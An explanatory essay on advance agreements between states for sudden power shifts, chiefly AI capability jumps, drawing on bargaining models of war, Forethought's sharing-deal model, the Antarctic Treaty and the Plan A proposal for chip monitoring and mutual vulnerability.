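# Agreeing in advance on how to respond to a sudden shift of power or AI capability

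## What an advance agreement on a sudden shift of power is

A contingency agreement is a deal in which two or more parties settle in advance what each will do if a specified uncertain event happens. Such deals are common in business. An insurer agrees to pay a homeowner if the house burns down, and a board ties its chief executive's pay to the future share price. Governments have also made them for much larger events. Around 1700, when Charles II of Spain was dying childless, France, England and the Dutch Republic agreed on how to divide his empire. After Kim Jong Il died, Paal (2011), in *North Korea*, urged Washington to open secret talks with Beijing about a possible breakdown in the country Kim had ruled. More recently, the event in question has been a sudden advance in artificial intelligence (AI) that leaves one country or company far ahead of the rest.

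In all of these cases, power shifts quickly from some parties to others. After the fall of a government, one signatory may well be strong enough to ignore the agreement, with no court able to enforce it. Fire insurance is different because the courts can still hold the insurer to its contract after a fire.

### The five parts, in an invented case

Every contingency agreement has parties, a trigger, a promised response, some degree of secrecy, and something that makes the parties keep to it. Suppose two neighbours, Aster and Brill, both border a third state, Corran, whose government can no longer pay its army. Corran keeps chemical weapons in a depot near Aster's frontier, and its one deep-water port lies near Brill's. Aster and Brill both fear that if Corran's government falls, each will send troops across the border for reasons that look defensive at home, and the two forces will run into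 each other.

The parties are Aster and Brill. Corran does not sign, since hardly any government would sign a plan for its own fall. Corran is the absent party, meaning a government, ruler or developer that has not signed the agreement but whose fall or rise it provides for. Corran's leaders have no say over the terms and a strong reason to find out what they are.

The trigger is the event or measurement that brings the agreed response into force. The two neighbours write that the agreement takes effect if Corran's government loses control of its capital for 72 hours, or if the guards abandon the depot. They avoid the word "collapse" because they could disagree for a week about whether it had happened. They still have to negotiate these conditions, because Aster, which is next door to the weapons, would like to act early, while Brill does not want Aster to send in its army because of a rumour.

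The promised response is what each party agrees to do, or not to do, once the trigger is met. Aster may send 2,000 specialists to the depot and must bring them home within 90 days. Brill will keep the port open and shelter refugees. Neither will send soldiers across the river through the middle of Corran. This last promise is purely one of restraint, and it may be worth more than the others because it keeps the two sides' soldiers apart.

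Aster and Brill could publish the whole text, admit that they consult about Corran but hide the terms, or deny everything. They choose to deny everything, which has a drawback: a border commander who has never heard of the river line cannot be relied on to stop at it, so some officers on both sides have to know about it.

To make the agreement hold, the neighbours post liaison officers at each other's border headquarters, where the officers would see troops moving. Each neighbour can also cancel a trade treaty that the other values. Whether this is enough depends on how much stronger the collapse makes one of them.

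### Arrangements that resemble it

Aster could skip the negotiation and write a contingency plan by itself, and there is a good case for doing at least that much. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* cites the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine as shocks whose underlying causes American policymakers could see coming, but whose hardest forms they mostly failed to plan for. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that states draw up such plans for advanced AI and also publish how they will act abroad once it exists. Publishing a plan helps rivals predict what a state will do, but it doesn't oblige the state to follow the plan. Two states following sensible plans could also still send their armies to the same depot.

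An if-then commitment is similar to the one-sided plan. It is a published pledge, usually from an AI company, to take a stated precaution if one of its models reaches a stated capability. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) called such capabilities tripwires, and described companies making educated guesses about where to set them and then revising the guesses as they learned more. The company that made the pledge can change both the tripwire and the precaution without asking anyone.

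A hotline lets leaders reach each other quickly but, unlike an advance agreement, leaves open what they will say or do next. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The US-China channel on AI is so far closer to a hotline than to an agreement, but IFP, a Washington think tank, has recommended that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to work out joint guidelines for rapid capability growth.

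A defence alliance is the hardest of these to distinguish from a contingency agreement because it has the same if-then form. NATO members, for example, treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. The two differ mainly in how the parties relate to the event. Allies promise to help each other against an outsider, and they make the promise public in the hope of deterring an attack. Aster and Brill are wary of each other, and announcing their agreement would not prevent Corran from running out of money.

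Some treaties bind from the day they enter into force. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes one under which states would halt the development of AI far more capable than any human until they can develop it safely. The parties would have to give something up immediately, whereas under a contingency agreement they may never have to. That makes a contingency agreement easier to sign, but it also makes it harder to know beforehand whether the parties intend to keep it.

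### Three kinds of event

Such agreements cover roughly three kinds of event: a collapse or succession, a threatened or scheduled handover, and a jump in capability. These events differ in who controls the timing, whether anyone can measure them, and whether the party that gains power is a signatory.

Nobody fully controls the timing of a collapse or a succession. Outsiders can tell that a ruler has died, even if the palace hides it for some days, but they can argue for a long time over whether a regime has collapsed. The party that loses power is normally not one of the signatories, and geography may let one signatory take more of what that party loses than the other.

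In a handover, control of a territory, a government or a company passes from one known holder to another. For example, a lease runs out, a board threatens to dismiss its chief executive, or a bidder announces that it will buy out the shareholders. Someone sets the timing, and if the handover is only a threat, they may be using it to bargain. It is usually easy to tell whether a handover has happened, because a vote or a transfer of title leaves a record. The new holder may well have signed the agreement. In 1984, China agreed with Britain on how it would govern Hong Kong after the 1997 transfer. A scheduled handover like this one stretches the definition a little because everyone knows the date, but people are still uncertain whether it will go ahead as planned and how the new holder will behave.

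A capability jump is a rise in what AI systems can do that is faster than governments and rivals had prepared for. Its timing depends largely on the developers, who may not see it coming themselves. Jumps are also hard to measure. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* warns that if rivals stand ready to sabotage each other's AI projects at the moment of danger, neither will be able to tell when that moment has come, and each may act on a misreading. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, reported on exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that matches people across most mental work. Their advice depended on how much time they thought was left, which depended on how each of them defined AGI. Those who believed that the first to build it would gain a lasting advantage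 wanted a more aggressive response. The party that gains power from a jump is quite likely to be a signatory to the agreement, or a company on a signatory's soil, but nobody can be sure beforehand which one.

The most extreme route to a capability jump is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems doing AI research rapidly accelerate AI progress. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes it as years of progress compressed into months or less. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today. Developers can run many copies of an AI system at once, so a system able to do those people's work would add the equivalent of millions of researchers. These would help build a better system, and the cycle would repeat.

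Whether the cycle speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, says that for the cycle to speed up, each doubling of research effort must at least double performance, many times in a row. If the first generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of its successors but the next raises it only by a factor of 1.5, progress speeds up briefly and then slows. In March 2025 Forethought estimated a roughly even chance that the cycle would accelerate through software improvements alone. The GovAI paper cites newer evidence of automation. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months before. That is the company's own figure, and it measures the share of work done by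 machines, which does not yet prove that the cycle is self-reinforcing. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the GovAI paper also lists factors that could stall or prevent an intelligence explosion: limits on computing hardware, diminishing returns, and research tasks that are hard to automate.

Governments worry most that such a process might give one actor a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. A lead of a few months matters little when progress is slow, but during an intelligence explosion those months could contain years of ordinary progress. According to InfoCom's account of the paper, a small lead could become decisive in this way, and even the prospect of that could provoke an international conflict.

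### The commitment problem and hastening

The prospect of a shift in power can start a war, even though the two sides could presumably strike a bargain that would spare them both the cost of fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) shows why they may fail to, even when neither is mistaken about the other's strength or motives. To illustrate, suppose that Aster and Brill dispute the revenue of a strait, worth 100 million crowns a year for the next ten years. If they fought over it today, Aster would have a 70% chance of winning. In a year, Corran will fall, Brill will inherit its arms factories, and the odds will be reversed. A war costs each side 100 million crowns, and the winner takes all the remaining revenue.

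If they fight now, Aster can expect 600 million (70% of a billion, less the cost of the war) and Brill 200 million. Both would do better to split the revenue 70 to 30 for all ten years, which would give Aster 700 million and Brill 300 million. But by the second year, Brill could expect 530 million from a war and only 270 million from keeping to that bargain, so it would demand new terms. Aster can foresee this. Even if Brill hands over the entire revenue in the first year, Aster can count on no more than 170 million from the other nine, for a total of 270 million. That is less than the 600 million it can expect from fighting now, so it attacks at once.

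This is a commitment problem because the party that the event strengthens will then gain by breaking its promise, and the other party knows this beforehand. Aster's war is a preventive attack, meaning one made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. Fearon adds that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, and not necessarily a future invasion. The danger is greatest when the coming shift is large relative to the losses from war. Powell (2006) found the same basic mechanism in both preemptive attacks and preventive war.

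*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to the period before one state develops superintelligence and sees a significant risk of war. The usual penalties for breaking a promise would help little, because, as Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out, a state that can win a decisive strategic advantage by reneging has no need to worry about sanctions or its reputation. A promise is therefore hardest to believe when a binding one would be most useful, since it would remove the other side's reason to attack.

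A separate danger is that an agreement, or news of it, can hasten the event that triggers it or make that event more likely. If news gets out that the neighbours have already settled who will run Corran's port, some of Corran's officers will start looking for a new employer, and lenders will call in their loans. Corran's ruler may turn on whichever neighbour he had thought of as a friend; Paal noted that North Korea watches Beijing for any sign of disloyalty, however trivial. Even if the agreement stays secret, promising Brill control of the port when Corran falls gives Brill one more reason to let Corran fall.

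### What a drafter has to answer

Anyone who drafts an agreement of this kind, or has to judge one, needs answers to four questions.

An advance agreement brings a gain if it leaves the parties better off than they would be with only their separate plans. Aster and Brill would both lose from a clash at the depot, so both gain by preventing it. If Brill were already certain of taking the depot and the port unopposed, Aster would have little to offer it.

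Whether an advance agreement will hold has to be judged for the day after the triggering event, given how strong or weak the event has left each party. Both parties' sincerity when they sign is very little assurance that they will comply then.

An agreement that isn't meant for publication has to stay secret for as long as secrecy matters. The neighbours' agreement, for example, has to stay secret through changes of government, and the officers who know about the river line have to keep it to themselves.

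To judge whether the agreement will make the event more likely, the drafter has to consider people outside the negotiations, especially Corran's generals and creditors, and what each signatory would gain when the event triggers the agreement.

Improving the agreement in one respect can weaken it in another. More liaison officers would make it easier for Aster and Brill to trust each other, but each additional officer might leak information. If they published the text, breaking it would do more harm to their reputations, but Corran's generals would also be able to read it immediately.

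## Whether to agree now or wait until the outcome is known

Waiting is usually sensible when the stakes are high and better information is coming. Two governments that wait until they see who has come out ahead will know more when they negotiate, and they won't spend years negotiating over an event that never happens. But some deals are possible only while the outcome is uncertain. A homeowner and an insurer can agree on a year's cover because neither knows whether the house will burn down. After a fire, the insurer has no reason to take on the loss, and after a year without one, the owner has no reason to pay for that year's cover.

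In its March 2026 paper, Forethought argues that sharing deals between great powers work the same way. As long as the US and China each think the other might win a decisive strategic advantage, both can gain by promising the other a share of whatever they win. Once one has won, the loser has nothing left to offer in exchange.

### How much there is to gain

Forethought illustrates this with a simple model. Without a deal, one of the two countries ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the other with 1. With a deal, they divide the 10,000 units. Both countries know and agree on the odds. They also value resources logarithmically, so every tenfold increase is worth the same to them. Going from 1 unit to 10, for example, matters as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

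On this base-10 logarithmic scale, 10,000 units have a value of 4 and 1 unit has a value of 0. An even chance of either has an average value of 2, the same as 100 units for certain. So each government should prefer any guaranteed amount above 100 units to an even chance of winning everything, and an even split would give it 5,000.

The same calculation works for other odds. If p is the chance that the US wins, the US would accept any guaranteed amount above 10,000^p units, and China any amount above 10,000^(1−p). The surplus is what remains after each has received its minimum:

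surplus = 10,000 − 10,000^p − 10,000^(1−p)

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus | Would both accept an even split? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | Yes |
| 0.90 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 | No |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | No |

An even split suits both sides only while p is between about 0.08 and 0.92. Outside that range they can still find a deal that both prefer to the gamble, but that deal has to heavily favour the stronger side. If p were 0.99, the US would want at least 91% of everything.

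### What it costs to wait

Forethought argues that a government that has fallen behind should not wait for its odds to improve, because both sides should expect the surplus to shrink, whatever the odds are today. Suppose the US has an 80% chance of winning, and next year's news is equally likely to move that to 65% or 95%. The surplus today is about 8,400 units. It would rise to about 9,600 at 65% but fall to about 3,700 at 95%, for an average of about 6,600.

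The stronger side might still prefer to wait. If the two always gave each side its minimum and split the surplus equally, the US would get about 5,800 units by signing today and an average of about 6,700 by signing next year. China can remove this reason to wait by offering the US 6,700 units now and keeping 3,300. Each side would then be certain of getting what it would otherwise get only on average. Because both dislike risk, both do better by signing today.

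This also means that the shrinking surplus overstates the harm from delay. The two have 10,000 units to divide whenever they sign, so if they were sure of reaching a deal next year, waiting would only make their shares uncertain. The much larger danger is that somebody wins first and they never reach a deal.

### Whether governments value power this way

Most of the gain in this model comes from assuming that governments value resources logarithmically. A government that valued its last unit as highly as its first would value an even chance of 10,000 units at about 5,000, so an even split would offer it nothing extra. Square-root utility falls between the two, and Forethought uses it in a smaller example. With square roots in the US-China model, each side would want at least 2,550 units at even odds, which cuts the surplus from 9,800 to about 4,900. A side with more than about a 70% chance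 of winning would reject an even split.

How much the loser keeps also matters. If the losing country could count on keeping 100 units instead of 1, even with logarithmic utility each side would want 1,000 units to give up an even chance of winning, ten times as much as before.

On the other hand, the model leaves out the losses from competing. If a race or a war would destroy 2,000 of the 10,000 units, a deal that prevented it would leave the two sides about 2,000 more units to share, even if both valued every unit equally. Aster and Brill could have made this kind of gain by dividing the strait's revenue without fighting.

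It is hard to say how governments weigh possible gains against possible losses. It seems plausible that they fear ruin more than they want to double an already enormous gain, and the history of Antarctica offers a little support for this. By the late 1950s, seven countries had claimed parts of the continent, and some of the claims overlapped. Beck cites John Heap, who worked on polar affairs at the British Foreign Office for nearly thirty years and thought that "fear of chaos" over the claims was a principal reason for the 1959 treaty. But officials in the same government don't always agree. According to Klotz, in *America on the Ice*, some American officials would have preferred to skip the negotiations and stake a US claim once and for all.

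A government may also care mainly about being ahead of its rival. An even split would require such a government to give up what it wants most, however many units it received. The case for an early deal can hold even when the exact shape of the curve is quite uncertain, but only if governments fear losing more than they value dominance.

### When both sides expect to win

Forethought assumes that the two sides agree on the odds. In practice, each might think it will probably win, if only because it knows more about its own secret projects than about its rival's. Under this mutual optimism, the chances of winning that the two sides give themselves add up to more than 100%.

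Moderate overconfidence does little harm in the model. If both governments put their own chances of coming out ahead at 80%, each would insist on at least about 1,600 units, leaving most of the 10,000 to bargain over. At 90%, each would insist on about 4,000. Above about 92.5%, each would insist on more than half, so no split could satisfy both.

Business negotiators often face the same problem. Bazerman and Gillespie's *Betting on the Future* (1999) recommends contingent contracts, the business counterpart of contingency agreements. A seller who expects a product to do well and a buyer who doubts it can agree on a low price now and a bonus if sales take off. Each side bets on its own forecast, so they don't have to settle who is right. Eliaz and Spiegler (2005), in *Speculative Contracts*, treat such contracts as bets between people with different beliefs, and point out that the difference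 may come from a bias such as over-optimism. That is a reason for some caution, since both sides can be willing to make a bet that one of them will lose.

A fixed split of the 10,000 units gives each side a set amount whoever wins. Instead, each government could promise to give the other 10% of the units if it wins. A government that is 95% sure of victory would turn down an even split, because it values its chance of winning everything at about 6,300 units. But if both sides make the 10% promise, it values its prospects at about 8,100 units, because it gives up little if it wins and avoids ruin if it loses. If the governments value units logarithmically, both would welcome this exchange until they were more than about 98% sure of winning. If they value units by their square root, the limit is about 86%. Very confident rivals may therefore be unable to agree on an even split but still both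 want a modest promise.

Disagreement over whether the event will happen can make a deal easier. If Brill thinks that Corran's government will last for decades, it will expect to lose almost nothing by promising to stay on its own side of the river. Aster, which expects a collapse within the year, may give up something valuable to get that promise.

### An older argument, from constitutions

The economists Buchanan and Tullock (1962) made a related case for early agreement in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*. They argue that self-interested people would agree on fair rules for making collective decisions because, when choosing a constitution, they can't tell whether they will be on the winning or losing side of any particular vote later on. Each therefore does best by supporting rules that work well for the average member.

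This argument doesn't depend on the logarithm, since good rules can raise the total that everyone shares. But it works only if there is a long series of decisions, so that people who lose on one can expect to win on another. It therefore fits rival factions in a country that will go through many successions better than it fits two powers who expect a single decisive contest.

Agreeing in advance also requires some equality at the start. Buchanan and Tullock accept that a group that knows it is dominant would never, on purely economic grounds, give weaker groups an equal part in government. Their theory is of little help for a society split into fixed camps where one is already dominant, although they think enough movement between groups can keep such camps from becoming permanent. Forethought's model leaves slightly more room for agreement between unequal parties, because even a side with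 a 99% chance of winning would accept a deal that removed its small risk of ruin if the terms were good enough.

### The case for waiting

The main argument against early deals is that people may give up something enormous before they understand it. Forethought takes this seriously and distinguishes it from ordinary disappointment. The worry is that people may later see that they reasoned badly, even given what they could have known at the time. A homeowner who buys insurance and never has a fire, by contrast, has lost some money but hasn't made a mistake.

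Forethought's example is Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums. A small group of insiders ended up with much of the wealth. Governments have better advisers than most of those citizens did, but their advisers have no experience of an intelligence explosion.

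Values can change as well as knowledge. In 1988 the countries that run Antarctica concluded the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, which set rules for mining when exploitable minerals there were still only a "possibility". Australia and France then decided against bringing it into force, and according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*, they pushed for an environmental agreement instead. By 1991 the same group of countries had agreed to ban mining. They didn't need to find out how much the minerals were worth to do so. If the 1988 convention had already been in force, acting on this change in values would probably have been much harder.

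An early written deal can also make later ones harder to reach. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2013) argue that a clause covering one event leaves the parties less to argue about if that event happens, but also creates a reference point that can hinder negotiations if something else happens. For example, the neighbours' agreement has Brill run Corran's port if the government falls. If Corran instead splits into two states, Brill may feel entitled to the port anyway, and the talks could go worse than if the port had never been mentioned.

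A government that waits, and then loses, would be relying on the generosity of a rival that no longer needs its cooperation. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of the Forethought paper, suggests that an agreement may not be necessary, because sufficiently thoughtful agents could make the insurance payments afterwards anyway. The winner would compensate the loser because it would have wanted the same treatment had it lost. This may be possible in principle, but the commenter admits there is no guarantee that everyone will be able to reason this way when it first matters.

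One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the summary wanted a different kind of deal, in which the US and China would agree not to build superintelligence until experts broadly agreed on how to make it safe. If the deal held, nobody would win in the meantime, so the parties would have time to learn more, reflect and bargain while they still had the chance to share.

### Signing early without signing everything away

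Forethought's simplest suggestion for limiting the damage from a bad early deal is a cap on the stakes. For private deals, it proposes that no individual could stake more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. A cap makes sense for governments too, and in the model it keeps much of the benefit of a larger deal. At even odds, if each side promises the other 10% should it win, the value of each side's prospects rises from 100 units to about 3,000, compared with 5,000 for an even split. A promise of just 1% raises it to about 1,000. The first small share adds the most value per percentage point because defeat would otherwise mean ruin.

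Forethought would also let parties cancel a deal that someone had clearly misjudged. Courts already do this in extreme cases, such as duress or mistake, but Forethought imagines much broader grounds, perhaps with a future AI model that both sides have chosen as the judge. This is more promising for individuals than for great powers. Two governments have no court above them, and the one that had just won would have the strongest motive to claim that it had misjudged the deal. Broad grounds for cancelling would therefore make it harder to hold a winner to its word.

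A third option is to agree on less, or for a shorter time. The philosopher William MacAskill proposes that states agree in advance only to hold a convention, which would then decide the substance. Forethought considers an agreement that covers only the resources likely to be useful in the next 20 years, with a commitment to renegotiate towards the end of that period. The parties would then risk less on what they understand now. But they would also know when the agreement's protection ended, and Forethought recognises that this encourages them to race for the strongest bargaining position. If the US and China expect to negotiate in year 20, any advantage either gains before then improves its terms, and each knows the other has the same incentive. They might compete almost as hard as they would have without a deal, and the agreement could collapse before it expires.

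Forethought's precedent for a time limit is the Antarctic Treaty. It says the treaty provided for a review after thirty years partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be, and that this provision arguably made the treaty possible. Under Article XII of *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), any country entitled to take part in the regular meetings could ask for a review conference from June 1991, once the treaty had been in force for thirty years. If nobody asked, the treaty continued rather than expiring.

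The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that the parties called no review conference in 1991 and had not formally amended the treaty in its first 60 years. The approaching date seems to have encouraged compromise, because negotiators hoped that settling the mining dispute by the anniversary would help to avoid a review.

The parties built a similar clause into the 1991 mining ban. According to Daily Maverick's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting*, the American delegation refused to sign without a way to withdraw, and its leader, Curtis Bohlen, said that future generations deserved the right to decide. The ban has no time limit. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*, lifting it before 2048 would require all the countries that govern the continent to agree. After that, any of them can request a review conference, where a majority could adopt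 a change as long as it included three quarters of the countries that governed the continent in 1991.

Some governments show signs of positioning themselves for that date. The Strategist's *The Madrid Protocol at 25* reports that Russia, China and Belarus have spoken publicly of a "future" interest in Antarctic resources. But this is far from a race, and 29 governments unanimously reaffirmed the ban at the Antarctic Treaty's 2016 meeting. According to MercoPress (2016), they did so partly to correct media reports that the ban would expire in 2048.

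Antarctica is an easy test, though, because no country was about to become strong enough to take the whole continent, and leaving the treaty is slow. After a review conference, a dissatisfied government would have to wait two years to see whether the agreed changes came into force, then give notice and wait another two years to leave. An entire intelligence explosion could take less than those four years. An AI agreement would need reviews every few months to keep up, and each review would give the parties another reason to race for an advantage before it took place.

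## Making the promise hold after power has shifted

Aster attacked Brill over the strait because it could not believe Brill's promises about the later years. Brill would have preferred a binding deal to that war, so it had good reason to look for a way to commit itself. How strong the commitment must be depends on how much Brill would gain by breaking it, and this is easier to see in a smaller version of the dispute.

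### A two-period example

Suppose the strait is worth 1 this year, 1 next year, and nothing after that. If Aster fights now, it has a 0.6 probability of winning and keeping the strait for both years. Each side loses 0.1 in any war, so Aster can expect 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1 from fighting now. If it waits, its chance of winning falls to 0.1. A war next year would then bring it 0.1 × 1 − 0.1 = 0, so Brill could demand the whole strait and Aster would gain nothing by refusing. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to Aster, even if Brill lets it have the whole strait this year. Since that is less than the 1.1 it expects from fighting now, Aster attacks.

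To prevent this, Brill has to promise Aster at least 0.1 of next year's revenue. Brill would rather pay that than fight, because it can expect 0.4 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.7 from a war now, while giving Aster all of this year's revenue and 0.1 of next year's would leave it with 0.9. But next year Brill could keep the 0.1, and Aster knows it. Brill will honor the promise only if breaking it would cost more than 0.1.

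So the penalty doesn't have to be ruinous, but Brill must still face it after becoming the stronger side. If the shift is small enough, peace doesn't require a promise. If Aster's odds fell only to 0.3, a war next year would still be worth 0.2 to Aster, so Brill would have to leave it that much anyway.

All this assumes, as Fearon does, that the stronger state makes a demand and the weaker one either accepts it or fights. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, asks when bargaining would fail even if the rising side gave away all it credibly could. He finds that bargaining fails when the amount the rising side can secure by fighting grows from one period to the next by more than the two sides together save by keeping the peace.

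In the example, peace saves the 0.2 that the two states would together lose in a war. Brill can secure 0.7 by fighting this year and 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.8 by fighting next year, a rise of only 0.1. If Aster bargains hard enough, it might therefore get as much as 0.2 out of Brill next year, because Brill would rather concede that than fight, even though it would probably win. But if Brill could take the strait next year with certainty and without losses, it could secure the full 1. That rise of 0.3 is more than the 0.2 that peace saves, so no amount of skilful bargaining would prevent war. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would be in roughly this position.

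In 1914, German leaders feared that Russia's growing army would let it push harder in the Balkans, which could endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a deal would have been so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. Louis XIV did sign a deal on the Spanish succession, but he abandoned it when he got a better offer.

### Growing in step

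Brill's promise would matter less if Brill never pulled so far ahead. Forethought suggests that two great powers could agree to grow in proportion, with each retaliating on a small scale whenever the other grew too fast. European states once had a similar practice called "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was supposed to let its rivals gain some too. Fearon interprets this as a way to reduce the incentive for a preventive attack.

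Suppose one country runs more AI chips than the deal allows and gains 3 units before its rival notices. The rival then withholds cooperation worth 1 unit a month. Cheating leaves the country worse off if it would otherwise have had more than three months of cooperation, provided it values future benefits nearly as much as present ones.

Tit-for-tat works only if the victim can still retaliate. Fearon compares two states with a large first-strike advantage to a pair of gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to be neighbours, tit-for-tat can't protect them, because whoever is shot first can't shoot back.

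An agreement to grow in step therefore needs small steps. Powell discusses a model in which two states bargain over land that makes its owner stronger. If every small concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, the states never fight. If one piece of land, such as a mountain pass, shifts those odds abruptly, they may fight. Under Powell's assumptions about how much war destroys, the shift has to be large. If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, control of the pass would have to shift the odds by at least 25 percentage points to make fighting certain. Even when the states stay at peace, though, the weaker one avoids war only by conceding a little more each time. Two powers that want to keep their original shares therefore have to stop the balance of power from shifting, not just slow the shift.

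The parties also have to be able to see whether the promise is being kept. The SALT and START treaties on nuclear arsenals relied on satellites and inspections. AI is harder to inspect. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI's military and civilian uses are so closely integrated that inspectors would have to pry into both military and economic secrets.

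The most detailed answer is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in 2026 and meant mainly as a recommendation. Under its Plan A, the US and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and delay superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and the two countries track AI chips. *Introducing Plan A* says new chips are easy to control because only a few companies can design them and only a few factories can make them. The two governments would have these firms supply only licensed customers, and would jointly audit the data centres.

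Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, defended the plan in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He estimates that about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centres, which leaves very little for a secret project. He argues that if a secret project could reach superintelligence in two years with so few chips, the open projects could get there in months. He is more worried about smuggling. If Beijing doesn't know where the chips smuggled into China are, it can't prove to Washington that it is complying, even if it wants to.

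Counting chips would still miss advances in software, which could give one country much more capable AI than another with the same number of chips. Plan A's public research is meant to address this. That is a lot to ask of two governments that distrust each other, but an agreement that monitored only hardware would not cover a sudden lead gained through software.

### Staying vulnerable to each other

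Another way to discourage each side from breaking the promise is to keep both sides vulnerable to retaliation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 did this by limiting American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles, so that neither country could expect to attack and then block the other's response. The treaty allowed either party to leave on six months' notice, and the US left in 2002. Russia could object but not prevent the withdrawal. Its large arsenal protected it afterwards, because American defences still could not have stopped a Russian nuclear strike.

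Forethought cites Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks and others described in 2025, as an AI version of this idea. Under MAIM, a state that tried to dominate the rest through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. Supporters of MAIM want rivals to tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let each other see what happens inside them.

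MAIM doesn't require anyone to trust a promise, but the threat of sabotage has to remain usable after the leader has pulled ahead. A leader whose AI had greatly improved its defences might no longer fear sabotage. Its rivals would foresee this and again have a reason to attack preventively while they still could.

Striking first could also bring an advantage. In Fearon's model, no peaceful division is stable once the gain from attacking first exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war. Suppose a country has a 70% chance of winning a prize worth 1 if it attacks, but only 40% if it waits for its rival to attack. If war costs each side 0.1, the country needs at least 0.6 of the prize to keep the peace. Its rival, which would win 60% of the time by striking first, needs at least 0.5, so together they need more than the whole prize. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been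 this extreme, and thinks they more often raise the risk of war by narrowing the range of possible bargains.

Retaliation is harder still when nobody can prove who attacked. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that everyone would notice a large missile strike, but sabotage might stay covert. A threat to punish sabotage would then be hard to carry out.

Nuclear weapons may limit how much any winner could take. In another chapter of the same volume, Fearon argues that even a state with massive economic and conventional military advantages from AGI could not safely invade a rival with a well-protected nuclear arsenal. It could not rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, or find other ways to deliver them. If he is right, conquest would remain extremely damaging for the attacker,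 and a breach that amounted to conquest would carry a penalty far above 0.1. But the loser might still have to accept much worse terms on trade, technology or the use of space, because it would be unlikely to start a nuclear war over those. As Mueller notes, leaders act on what they believe. If they wrongly expect a rival to neutralise their arsenal, they may attack anyway.

Plan A uses vulnerability more narrowly. It would slow AI down while the world goes on building data centres, which creates a danger if the deal collapses. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that countries a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away by 2033, because they would have so many more chips. The plan therefore proposes what it calls mutually assured compute destruction, in which each country would be able to destroy the data centres the other had built since signing.

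Kokotajlo recommends two ways to make the promise hold. One is to design new chips that stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the rival country. The other, much cruder, is for the US to build its new data centres in Mongolia and China to build its own in Canada. If the deal broke down, each country could seize its rival's data centres without firing missiles at the rival's home territory, and the staff would presumably wreck the chips first. He recommends both methods partly because he accepts that someone might hack the codes. If Canadians or Mongolians objected, he would look for other hosts and offer them money or influence over AI.

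This would remove most of what a cheat could gain from the chips built during the deal, but not any lead a country had when it signed. A country that was behind in 2029 might therefore be behind again when the race resumed.

A critique posted online, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan explains how the two countries could destroy each other's data centres but not how they would settle a dispute before it came to that. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes a worrying breakthrough, and the American president and Xi Jinping threaten and shout at each other until they agree on a ban. The critic contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedures are supposed to produce different results than a contest of strength would. A reply from the plan's side concedes that the rules are loose and invites better ones, but maintains that openness and mutual vulnerability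 would still be a large improvement on the present.

That may be true, but the critic's more serious objection is that either country could use its power of destruction for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If the US economy came to depend more on AI chips than China's did, China might gain by triggering the destruction of both countries' chips. A penalty that deterred Washington could then be too weak to deter Beijing. The two countries would have to keep both their capabilities and their dependence on chips roughly equal, and a shift in either could reopen the commitment problem. Plan A itself puts the chance that governments adopt it or something like it at only 5–20%, and Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe even then.

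### AI systems that enforce the terms

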